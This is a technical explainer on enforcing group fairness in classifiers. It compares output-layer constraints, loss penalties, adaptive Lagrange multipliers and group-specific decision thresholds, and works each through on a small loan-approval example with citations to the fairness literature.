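# Enforcing group fairness in a model's output layer instead of through loss weights

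## Group fairness measures and where a model can enforce them

Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions on the outputs of a predictive model. Each condition requires some average, such as the share of loan applicants that a bank approves, to be equal or nearly equal across groups defined by an attribute such as sex, race or age. Researchers began studying group fairness as models came to inform decisions about credit, hiring and criminal justice. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, motivate their work partly with the case of Amazon, which stopped developing a hiring model that turned out to be biased by gender. Withholding the attribute from the model does not solve the problem, because other features often predict the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in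 Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings.

Developers can build a fairness condition into a model at several points. They often add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. They can also design the output layer so that it can only produce outputs that meet the condition.

### From an application to a decision

Suppose a bank uses a very small model to predict whether applicants will repay. Applicant A1 earns 48 thousand a year and has missed one payment. The model multiplies each of these two features by a weight (0.05 per thousand of income, −0.8 per missed payment) and adds a constant of −0.75, which gives 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.85. This raw output, or logit, represents the log-odds of "yes, will repay". A neural network has far more weights and does more arithmetic, but it ends with the same kind of number.

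A raw output can take any value, so the model passes it through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The bank reads this value, the score, as a probability of repayment. A1's score is 0.70. The bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.5, so A1 gets the loan.

A model's output activation is its last function, which turns raw outputs into the predictions people use. Here it is the sigmoid, or the sigmoid plus the threshold if the bank looks only at the decision. A model that chooses among several classes usually ends in a softmax, which raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and sum to 1.

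The weights come from training on past loans. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For yes/no problems the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With a score of 0.70, A1's loss is 0.36 if A1 repays and 1.20 if A1 defaults. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure fails when a threshold turns scores into decisions. A small change to a weight may move A1's score from 0.70 to 0.71 without changing the decision, so the slope of the decision is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the weights. Much of the variety among fairness measures comes from attempts to get around this problem.

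### The measures on eight applicants

Here are A1 and seven other applicants. To make the arithmetic complete, we assume the bank somehow learns whether each would have repaid, including those it turned down.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Approved at 0.5 | Repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| A2 | A | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| A3 | A | 0.55 | yes | no |
| A4 | A | 0.15 | no | no |
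| B1 | B | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| B2 | B | 0.45 | no | yes |
| B3 | B | 0.40 | no | no |
| B4 | B | 0.25 | no | no |

Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for repayment and s for the score. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

The bank approves three of four applicants in group A and one of four in group B. The approval rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap is 0.5. In practice, a developer allows a gap up to a tolerance, which Sakata and Fukuchi write as δ and other researchers as ε. The tolerance is in the same units as the gap, so δ = 0.05 means five percentage points.

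Mean-score parity compares average scores instead of approvals:

E[s | A] = E[s | B]

Both groups' scores add up to 2.00, so both means are 0.50 and the table satisfies the condition exactly. Yet the bank approves three times as many people in group A. One very high score raises group B's mean, while two of its members score just under the threshold.

The averaged measure is easier to enforce than a count of approvals, as Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) explain in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*. Counting approvals takes a step function, which has no useful gradient and makes the set of permitted predictions non-convex, so the best permitted prediction is hard to compute. Averages avoid both problems. The paper describes the averaged conditions as workable proxies in classification, and as often exactly the right goal where the score is itself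 the product, as in a wage estimate. Whether predictions pass also depends on the scale being averaged. Two of the paper's experiments equalise average logits, and on that scale the eight applicants no longer pass, because the mean logits are about −0.07 for group A and 0.12 for group B.

The name of a fairness measure doesn't reliably show which measure a method enforces. *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2020) defines demographic parity by rates of positive predictions but estimates it during training from average predicted probabilities. With that estimate, the gap in the table would be zero.

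Demographic parity takes no account of who repays. Hardt and colleagues object that it lets a bank accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | A, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

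With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, the share of repayers the bank approves. With y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters the bank approves. In group A the bank approves both repayers and one of the two defaulters, for rates of 1 and 0.5. In group B it approves one of two repayers and neither defaulter, for rates of 0.5 and 0. Both gaps are 0.5. The averaged version of this measure hides even more. The two groups' repayers have mean scores of 0.65 and 0.675, and their defaulters have mean scores of 0.35 and 0.325. With a tolerance of 0.05 on those averages, the bank would pass even though it turns down half of group B's repayers and none of group A's.

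The last measure is a ratio. With r for a group's positive rate or its mean score,

prule = min(r_A, r_B) / max(r_A, r_B)

and 1 means parity. On approvals the table gives 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33; on mean scores it gives 1. The name goes back to the "p%-rule". Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, set out its best-known instance, the 80% rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8. A ratio and a difference can rank the same two situations differently. Approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, and rates of 0.4 and 0.3 differ by only 0.1, but the prule is 0.75 in both. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering*, prefer the ratio for this reason. They score the members of networks, such as users of a social network, and their scores may carry an unknown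 common factor, which a ratio cancels.

Eight people are enough to illustrate the calculation but far too few for an audit, because one more approval would raise group B's rate from 0.25 to 0.50. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing such point estimates with a fixed cutoff produces false alarms in small groups, and proposes statistical tests instead.

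Rankings have no approvals to count, so *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) compares groups by their average exposure. An item's exposure is the attention it receives on average, which equals the probability that it lands in each position times the share of users who look at that position, summed over all positions.

### Output constraints, penalties and multipliers

Let z be the raw outputs for all the cases a model handles together, g the output activation, and C the set of predictions that meet some fairness condition. The activation imposes an output constraint if g(z) lies in C for every possible z. The weights affect the predictions only through z, so no setting of the weights can break the condition. Even a network with random weights would meet it, so meeting it does not show that the predictions are useful.

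A sigmoid already guarantees a score between 0 and 1, and a softmax guarantees scores that sum to 1. *HardNet* (2024) likewise notes that some conventional network components enforce certain hard constraints. A fairness constraint adds a set C that ties different people's predictions together, and the layer guarantees only that the predictions satisfy C. If C is mean-score parity, the activation can leave the eight applicants' scores unchanged, and the approval gap remains 0.5.

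A penalty leaves the output activation alone and changes the loss:

loss = average prediction loss + λ × unfairness

The developer picks the penalty weight λ before training. It sets the rate at which training trades accuracy for fairness, but not the size of the gap, which is one reason developers find λ hard to choose. The finished model still ends in an ordinary sigmoid, which does not prevent a large gap. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that, for constraints in general, penalising violations during training does not guarantee that a network will satisfy the constraint when it makes predictions.

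A Lagrange multiplier enters the loss in the same place as λ, but training adjusts it as it goes. After each step the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (gap − ε))

where η is a step size. Say the tolerance ε is 0.1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at zero. A gap of 0.5 raises λ to 0.2, and the next step on the weights puts more effort into fairness. If the gap later falls to 0.04, λ drops by 0.03 and accuracy gets more of the effort. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ never moves. Padala and Gujar train their networks with an adjustable multiplier of this sort.

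The developer can now state the tolerance directly, which is an improvement. But the multiplier is used only during training, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint met on the training data may not hold on new data. They explain that developers still use multipliers, even though an output constraint would achieve more, because building a condition into a model by projection or a specialised architecture requires a problem with the right structure, which deep learning often lacks. Group fairness is a comparatively easy case because its conditions concern averages of the outputs, which are available at the end of the model.

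### Adding the function afterwards or training through it

Post-processing changes a model's outputs after training. Hardt and colleagues, for example, derive new decisions from an existing system's score and the applicant's group alone, without changing the system itself. Sakata and Fukuchi stress an advantage of this approach, which is that the developer can tighten or loosen the fairness tolerance later without retraining.

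Surveys usually sort fairness methods by timing. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the standard categories of pre-processing, which alters the training data, in-processing, which alters the training itself, and post-processing. Output constraints can be either in-processing or post-processing, because they are defined by the form of the model's last function, regardless of when the developer attaches it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use the same rescaling function as a baseline that corrects finished scores and as the output activation of a network they then train. Troxell and colleagues do likewise with a projection, which replaces a batch of predictions with the nearest batch that meets the fairness condition.

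Post-processing and training through the output layer give the same fairness guarantee, but the weights are trained on different losses. In post-processing, the weights are trained to minimise the error of the raw predictions and never adapt to the correction, which is applied afterwards. In training through the layer, the loss compares the corrected predictions with the true outcomes, and the gradient passes back through the correction to the weights.

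Suppose a batch contains one applicant from each group, and a function enforces equal means by replacing both scores with their average. If the function is applied only after ordinary training, it removes any difference between the two scores that the model may have learned. If it is in place during training, the loss depends only on the average, so its gradient pushes both scores by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the average, which is the part of the scores that the constraint preserves. This requires a function with informative slopes, which a hard threshold does not have.

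### One applicant at a time, or a whole batch

Some output activations, such as a sigmoid or a threshold that varies by group, compute each prediction from one applicant's raw output. If the bank keeps a threshold of 0.5 for group A and lowers it to 0.3 for group B (a logit of about −0.85), it approves three of the four applicants in each group. In this table the change also equalises the true and false positive rates, but that is a coincidence that would be rare in real data. The bank has to choose these thresholds in advance from a sample of applicants, so the constraint holds for that sample and extends to new applicants only to the extent that they resemble it. If the bank retrains the weights without choosing the thresholds again, the constraint is no longer guaranteed even for the original sample.

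Other activations need everyone's raw outputs to compute any one person's prediction. Suppose a fifth loan applicant joins group B with a score of 0.80. The group's mean rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and a function that restores parity by scaling group B down multiplies all the group's scores by 0.89. B1's score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, even though nothing about B1 has changed.

| Mechanism | What the finished model takes in at once | Must it know each person's group? |
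|---|---|---|
| Penalty or multiplier in the loss | one case | no |
| Group-specific threshold | one case | yes |
| Rescaling of group scores | the whole batch | yes |
| Projection onto the condition | the whole batch | yes |
| Ranking layer with an exposure constraint | the whole list | yes |

A batch of one is a problem for the rescaling and projection rows, since a single applicant gives no second group to compare with. Padala and Gujar observe that fairness measures make sense only across a batch with members of every group, and they train on batches of 500 or 1,000. They face this problem only during training, but a bank whose model uses a batch activation faces it again whenever it scores a single applicant.

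Equalized odds is also difficult to enforce with batch activations because its formula contains Y, whether the applicant repays, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. Thresholds avoid this problem because the bank can fit them on old loans with known outcomes and then apply them using only the score and the group, as Hardt and colleagues do.

The last column of the table also raises a legal problem, since the law in some settings limits the use of group membership in a decision. Zafar and colleagues designed their method to work within that limit. They constrain the correlation between group membership and the classifier's raw output during training, and the trained classifier uses only the other features.

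## The case against searching over penalty weights

Suppose the bank wants its approval rates for groups A and B to differ by at most 0.10. To get there with a penalty, it picks a weight λ, trains the model, measures the gap, and starts again with another λ if the gap is too large or needlessly small. The case against this search has five premises:

1. λ has no fixed relation to the gap it produces, so the bank can only find a target gap by training repeatedly.
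2. Several groups or criteria need several weights, and the number of combinations multiplies.
3. The penalty acts on averages over the training data, in which opposite violations can cancel.
4. The penalised quantity is usually a smooth stand-in for the real measure.
5. Some trade-offs between accuracy and fairness don't result from any λ.

Some of these are much stronger than others, and the ones about averages and stand-ins count against many output constraints as well.

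### Finding a weight that gives the right gap

With λ = 2, training reduces the gap as long as each 0.01 reduction adds no more than 0.02 to the prediction loss. How small the gap becomes depends on how far it can be reduced at that rate with the given data and model, which the bank doesn't know before training. A weight that works for one architecture or task may also fail on another, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

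One experiment required a small classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target met the requirement with 74% accuracy, whereas a multiplier adjusted during training hit the target with 84% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a finer sweep between weights of 1 and 2.15 may well find a suitable value, but a coarse grid can miss it.

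Bisection needs fewer training runs than a grid search. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a network with half of its parameters set to zero. They bracketed the target with two runs and then halved the interval five times, for a total of seven full training runs. Seven runs take little time for a small credit model but a long time for a model that takes weeks to train.

Bisection also needs the gap to change continuously with λ. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that it does under certain technical conditions, mainly that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Their algorithm, SearchFair, relies on this to find λ by binary search. A neural network's training loss is not strongly convex. When Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex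 Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, trained models with penalties alone on data about law students, a stronger penalty did not always reduce unfairness. They attribute this to the training problem becoming harder to solve as the penalty grows.

Ramirez and colleagues also object on grounds of accountability. If a bank commits itself to a gap of at most 0.10, anyone can check the claim, and raising the limit to 0.15 is a visible change of policy. Lowering the penalty weight λ also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty is reasonable when fairness is a preference to weigh against accuracy and nobody has set a limit.

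### Four weights and ten thousand runs

If the bank compares five age groups, using one as the reference, it has four gaps to control and may want a weight for each. With 10 candidate values per weight, the full grid has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, and each requires training a separate model. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) reports that a typical model in its experiments took about 100 minutes to train. At that rate, training the full grid on one machine would take almost two years.

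A developer can adjust one weight at a time or try combinations at random instead of filling in the whole grid, so 10,000 is closer to a worst case than to a typical number. But adjusting one weight at a time is difficult because the weights interact. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, found constraints easier for practitioners to specify for this reason. Their example is a classifier that must have 80% recall in India, meaning that it finds 80% of the actual positives there. That requirement means the same thing even if a developer adds a hundred similar ones for other places, but the right penalty weight for India may change with each addition.

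Another way to avoid searching over many weights is to put all the gaps under a single one. *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI* (Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2024) penalises a weighted mean of the groups' gaps, multiplied by one λ. This makes the search one-dimensional again, but the developer can no longer control each group's gap separately. A mean of 0.05 over four gaps could come from four gaps of 0.05, or from one of 0.20 and three of zero.

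### Averages in which violations cancel

Suppose the bank has two branches of equal size with the same mix of applicants. One approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and the other does the reverse. Both groups then have an overall approval rate of 60%, so a penalty on the overall gap is zero. An output constraint on the overall rates would also permit this pattern, which satisfies demographic parity as usually defined. With either method, the remedy is to measure fairness in each branch instead of over the whole bank. The objection to penalties is stronger in ranking, where the condition should hold for every query but a penalty on the average lets gaps in different queries offset one another.

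Whether opposite gaps in different training batches cancel depends on where the developer takes the absolute value. Padala and Gujar take the absolute gap within each batch and then average, so a batch that favours group A can't offset one that favours group B. This adds noise, because even a model with no overall gap will show some gap in most batches. Larger batches reduce the noise but slow learning, as Magnini and colleagues note. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, add up signed contributions instead, so opposite gaps cancel. Their batches give an unbiased estimate of the penalty on the full data.

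Individuals within a group can also offset one another. Bendekgey and Sudderth built an artificial dataset on which an ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.89 and a gap in positive rates of 0.33. Penalising the difference between the groups' mean raw outputs cut the gap to 0.03 but lowered accuracy to 0.74. They then added one extreme but correctly classified positive case to the disadvantaged group, which made no difference to the ordinary classifier. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 0.53 at the same gap, because that case's enormous raw output dominated the group's mean. A layer that equalises mean raw outputs would be vulnerable to the same outlier.

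### Penalising a stand-in

Training can't follow the slope of an approval count, so penalties usually replace each decision with a smooth function of the model's raw output, or logit. The simplest choice is the logit itself. Lohaus and colleagues show that this linear stand-in ignores the model's intercept, the constant added to every logit. Among the eight loan applicants, the mean logits are about −0.07 in group A and 0.12 in group B, a difference of 0.19. If the bank adds 0.5 to every logit, both means rise by 0.5, so the difference and the penalty stay the same. But B2 and B3 now cross the approval threshold and no one in group A does, so the gap in approval rates drops from 0.5 to zero.

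The mismatch gets worse as models become more flexible. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When the classifier was very flexible, tightening the limit on the linear stand-in had no effect on the real gap. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by moving a few people's raw outputs a long way, which shifts the group mean while changing few decisions.

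Bendekgey and Sudderth found that some stand-ins can also make training diverge. Since a stand-in gap of zero may leave a real gap, they let the penalty push the signed stand-in below zero. If the stand-in has no lower limit, the training loss has no minimum above some critical λ, and a single model weight can grow without limit while predictions deteriorate. In one model for Adult, the critical value was about 0.066 and came from a column for protective services jobs, which applies to only 4% of people. A bounded stand-in, such as the sigmoid, avoids this problem.

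The same objection can apply to output constraints. A layer that guarantees equal mean scores doesn't guarantee equal approval rates, as the example of the eight applicants showed. The layer does meet its condition exactly, which a penalty may fail to do; the experiments on projection layers later in the report include measured cases. Thresholds are different because the bank can choose them by counting actual approvals.

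### A trade-off that no weight reaches

Suppose the bank can choose among three models:

| Model | Error | Gap | Error + λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.20λ |
| B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 + 0.08λ |
| C | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Under the rule "gap at most 0.10", models B and C qualify, and the bank picks B because it makes fewer errors. To pick B using a penalty, the bank would need a weight λ that gives B the lowest total of error rate plus λ times the gap. B's total is lower than A's only if 0.04 < 0.12λ, so λ must be above 1/3. It is lower than C's only if 0.08λ < 0.02, so λ must be below 1/4. No λ meets both conditions. Model A has the lowest total for every λ below 0.30, and model C has the lowest for every λ above it. At 0.30, A and C tie at 0.16, while B's total is 0.164.

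On a graph with the gap on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, all the points with the same total lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the total means finding the lowest such line that touches one of the models. The straight segment from A to C has an error of 0.136 at a gap of 0.08, and B lies above it at 0.14, so for every λ the lowest line touches A or C and misses B. If B's error were 0.13, it would lie below the segment and some λ would select it. A trade-off curve is convex when it never rises above the straight segment between two of its points, and on a convex curve every point is optimal for some λ.

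Ramirez and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty weight exists when the loss and the constraint are convex functions of the model's parameters. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In the paper's counterexample, the goal is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit, such as 0.5. The best permitted x is π/6. Minimising cos(x) + λ sin(x) instead gives π/2 whenever λ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 whenever λ is above 1, which is stricter than necessary.

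How often this matters is an empirical question. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) traced the trade-off between overall error and the error of the worst-off group for a model that predicts which customers of a Portuguese bank will open a term deposit. The curve was convex for log-loss, which is itself convex, and had a similar shape for classification error. Such a curve has no hidden model B. But the bank can't easily check this in advance, because it would have to trace the curve near its target.

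The proof also depends on a penalty proportional to the gap. If the bank penalises the squared gap, B has the lowest penalised loss for any λ between about 1.2 and 3.1. If it penalises only the part of the gap above 0.10, B has the lowest penalised loss for every λ above 0.4. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations from their criticism. The premise therefore holds for the usual weighted sum but not for penalties in general. It also assumes exact minimisation, and a network that settles in a local minimum might end up at B by luck.

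### Multipliers that training adjusts

With an adjustable multiplier, the bank states its tolerance and the training algorithm searches for the weight. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and one run updates all of them, so the bank no longer has to try 10,000 combinations. It still has to choose the multiplier's step size, but results are less sensitive to that choice than to λ. In the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues met the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, using the same grid of values at which every fixed weight had failed. Each run took about 5% longer with the adjustable multiplier.

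In the three-model example, a plain multiplier still doesn't find B. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, the step size is 0.5, and the bank retrains to the exact minimum after each update. While λ is below 0.30, retraining gives model A, whose gap is 0.10 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.05 each time. Once λ passes 0.30, retraining gives model C, whose gap is 0.10 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 and retraining gives A again. Cotter and colleagues warn of such oscillation in non-convex problems. Ramirez and colleagues damp it by making λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. With enough damping, they solved the cosine problem at every limit they tried, but the amount of damping is another setting to tune.

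Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) use the alternation in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Their final classifier chooses one of several models at random for each prediction. If the bank uses A for half of its applicants and C for the other half, its expected gap is 0.10 and its expected error is 0.13, which is better than B's 0.14. Randomizing fills in the straight segments between models, so the trade-off curve becomes convex and no longer has unreachable points. Cotter and colleagues show that randomizing over m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, so a single constraint requires only two models.

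The drawback is that two applicants with identical files can get different decisions by chance. Cotter and colleagues also tested single models for situations where random decisions are unappealing, but these models lack the guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues train a new classifier in every round, on examples whose weights reflect the current multipliers, so their method automates the repeated training but doesn't eliminate it. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends this approach from yes/no decisions to tasks with more than two classes.

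A multiplier that responds to average probabilities, like Padala and Gujar's, still relies on a stand-in for the model's actual decisions. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) proposes updating the model's weights using the gradient of a smooth stand-in, but updating the multipliers using the real count of decisions. If the stand-in gap has shrunk to 0.05 but the approval gap is still 0.20, the multiplier keeps rising. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, use a similar division to train a single model. They update each group's weight in the loss from the real fairness measure, sometimes to below zero for an advantaged group. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee and that a fair solution may not exist.

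To help constraints hold for new applicants, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposes fitting the model's weights on one dataset and the multipliers on another, so that the model can't satisfy the constraint just by memorising its training examples.

### Hard limits on a sharper stand-in

Khatti and colleagues still use average scores as a stand-in for approval rates, but they make the stand-in more accurate and put a limit on it instead of adding a penalty. They multiply each raw output by a large factor, such as 50, before passing it through a sigmoid (a smooth step function). Almost everyone then scores close to 0 or 1, so the average score is nearly an approval rate. Their solver handles the limit by solving a simplified constrained problem at every step. The ratios of real approval rates closely matched the targets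 with the multiplication, but were far from them without it.

They also give a theorem bounding the remaining error. If every score lies within γ of 0 or 1 and the stand-in gap is at most ε, the theorem puts the real gap at no more than ε + γ. This bound is slightly too low. Suppose a model approves five of ten people in one group, scoring them 0.9 and the rest 0, and three of ten in the other, scoring them 1 and the rest 0.1. The mean scores are 0.45 and 0.37, so ε is 0.08. Since γ is 0.1, the bound is 0.18, but the approval gap is 0.20. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is nearly the same when γ is small.

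A hard limit doesn't ensure a useful model. On the Adult dataset, Khatti and colleagues reached an accuracy of 81.4% when they required the lower of the two groups' positive rates to be at least 0.8 times the higher. When they added a second fairness constraint, accuracy fell to 75.7%, which is about what a model scores by predicting the lower income bracket for everyone. Such a model meets their ratio constraint trivially, because both groups have a positive rate of zero.

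### One network for every weight

Taufiq and colleagues keep the weighted sum but shorten the search by training one network instead of many. They adapt You Only Train Once (YOTO), in which the network takes λ as an extra input. Each training step draws a random λ, gives it to the network along with the applicants' features, and uses the same λ in the loss. Afterwards the developer can enter any λ and get roughly the model that separate training with that weight would have produced. One such network took about 105 minutes to train, while 40 separate models took about 100 minutes each, and its trade-offs were consistent with theirs. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) likewise trains a single model whose trade-off the user sets at prediction time, with results similar to those of separately trained models.

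The bank still can't tell from λ what the gap will be, but it can measure the gap on held-out data for a hundred values of λ in one session. Four weights would still have 10,000 combinations, but each would need only an evaluation instead of a training run, provided that one network can learn the whole family of models. The network approximates the minimisers of the weighted sum, though, so the bank still can't obtain model B.

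None of these replies removes the problem with averages, since they all limit or penalise the same group averages. They differ on the other premises:

| Reply | Repeated training | Many weights | Stand-in for the real measure | Unreachable trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable multiplier (Padala and Gujar) | solved, apart from the step size | solved | remains | remain without damping |
| Multipliers that follow real counts (Cotter and colleagues) | solved, apart from the step size | solved | mostly solved | solved with a lottery |
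| Lottery over models (Agarwal and colleagues) | automated | solved | mostly solved | solved |
| Hard limit on a sharp stand-in (Khatti and colleagues) | solved | solved | small error remains | solved, up to local minima |
| One network for all weights (Taufiq and colleagues) | cost solved | cost reduced | remains | remain |

### Predicting without the group label

Even if all five premises are true, penalties still have the advantage that the finished model doesn't need anyone's group label. The multiplier methods share this advantage, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a main advantage over post-processing. Bendekgey and Sudderth add that group-specific decision boundaries can result in different decisions for two people with identical features.

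A bank that is not allowed to use applicants' group labels could train a second model to guess each applicant's group and apply the output constraint to the guesses. Bendekgey and Sudderth see little moral difference between this and using the group itself. They also report that one such method achieved small reductions in unfairness but often failed to achieve large ones.

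## Group-specific thresholds for yes/no decisions

A bank that is allowed to use applicants' group labels can leave the training loss alone and adjust the model's outputs instead. The simplest output activation for this adds a fixed offset to every logit (raw output) in a group, and the bank approves anyone whose total is above zero. Subtracting 0.41 from group A's logits has the same effect as raising group A's threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, because log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.41. Many pairs of offsets equalise the approval rates, but some reduce accuracy more than others.

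### Which decisions to change

Suppose for now that the eight applicants' scores are true probabilities. A3's score of 0.55 then means that 55% of all applicants with the same group and features as A3 repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves three people in group A and one in group B. Changing one decision moves that group's approval rate by 0.25, so the bank has to change two decisions to make the two rates equal.

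If the bank refuses A3, it will be right 45% of the time instead of 55%, so it loses 0.10 correct decisions on average. It also loses 0.10 by approving B2, whose score is 0.45. Approving B3 loses 0.20, as does refusing A2. In general, reversing the better decision for someone with score s reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2s − 1|.

Thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B, which also equalise the approval rates, reverse the decisions on B2 and B3 at a cost of 0.30. Refusing A3 and approving B2 costs only 0.20. It is cheaper to move both thresholds a little than to move one a lot, because the cost of each reversal grows with the distance from 0.5. (In the table, A3 defaults and B2 repays, so both reversals turn out to be right. With true probabilities, that is luck.)

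### The threshold formula

The same reasoning works for a whole population. Let group 1 be the group with the higher approval rate and group 0 the other, let p₁ and p₀ be their shares of all applicants, and let η be an applicant's true probability of repaying. Approving someone instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1. It also changes the gap in approval rates, by an amount proportional to 1/p₁ for a member of group 1 and −1/p₀ for a member of group 0. If the bank puts a price t on the gap, it should approve an applicant when the benefit exceeds the price:

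group 1: 2η − 1 > t/p₁

group 0: 2η − 1 > −t/p₀

Solving for η gives the two thresholds:

group 1: η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

group 0: η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

Setting t so that the gap equals the tolerance δ gives the most accurate rule that meets the tolerance. This rule maximizes accuracy minus t times the gap, so any more accurate rule would have a gap larger than δ. If the gap is already within δ at t = 0, both thresholds stay at 0.5.

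Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that a constant threshold for each group is optimal for a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the thresholds for any chosen tolerance. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about finding the statistical test that detects the most true effects at a fixed rate of false alarms. In their version accuracy replaces detection and the gap replaces the false alarms. (One of their corollaries omits the 2 in the denominator. This must be a misprint, since the general formula behind it includes the 2.)

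With groups of equal size and t = 0.1, the shift is 0.1/(2 × 0.5) = 0.1, so the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.41 and −0.41 as logits. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, the cut-offs for the same t are 0.5625 and 0.25. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because each approval changes a small group's rate more, so each decision the bank reverses there narrows the gap more.

The parameter t plays the same role as a penalty weight λ on the error rate. At t = 0.1, closing the gap by another 0.01 lowers accuracy by about 0.001. But the bank can find t after training by counting approvals, without retraining the model. Zeng and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance when every possible classifier is available. Every point on the curve then corresponds to some t, so no trade-off on it is unreachable. Convexity also means that each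 further reduction of the same size in the gap raises the error by at least as much as the one before.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a weaker alternative to equalized odds, compares only true positive rates. Approving an applicant affects that rate in proportion to η, their probability of repaying, so the fairness adjustment for each approval is also proportional to η. The thresholds become q₁/(2q₁ − t) for group 1 and q₀/(2q₀ + t) for group 0, where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and repay. If both shares are 0.25 and t is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.625 and about 0.417.

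Menon and Williamson show that if the bank can't use the group label when it makes a decision, the optimal threshold varies from applicant to applicant. The threshold rises with the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1, given their other features. A second model that predicts the group, as in the previous section, can estimate this probability. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives individual threshold corrections of this kind for several sensitive attributes at once.

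### The FairBayes procedure

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, replace them with a trained model's estimates. Their procedure, FairBayes, has five steps:

1. Train a model to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, with an ordinary loss and no fairness term.
2. Estimate p₁ and p₀ by the groups' shares of the sample.
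3. Count approvals at t = 0. If the gap is within δ, keep both thresholds at 0.5.
4. Otherwise, search for the t closest to zero that brings the gap within δ.
5. Apply the two resulting thresholds to new applicants.

The search in step 4 is easy because the gap never grows as t increases. A higher t raises group 1's threshold, which can only remove approvals there, and lowers group 0's, which can only add them. The bank can therefore use binary search. Take the eight applicants with group A as group 1 and δ = 0.1, and search between 0 and 0.5:

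| t | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
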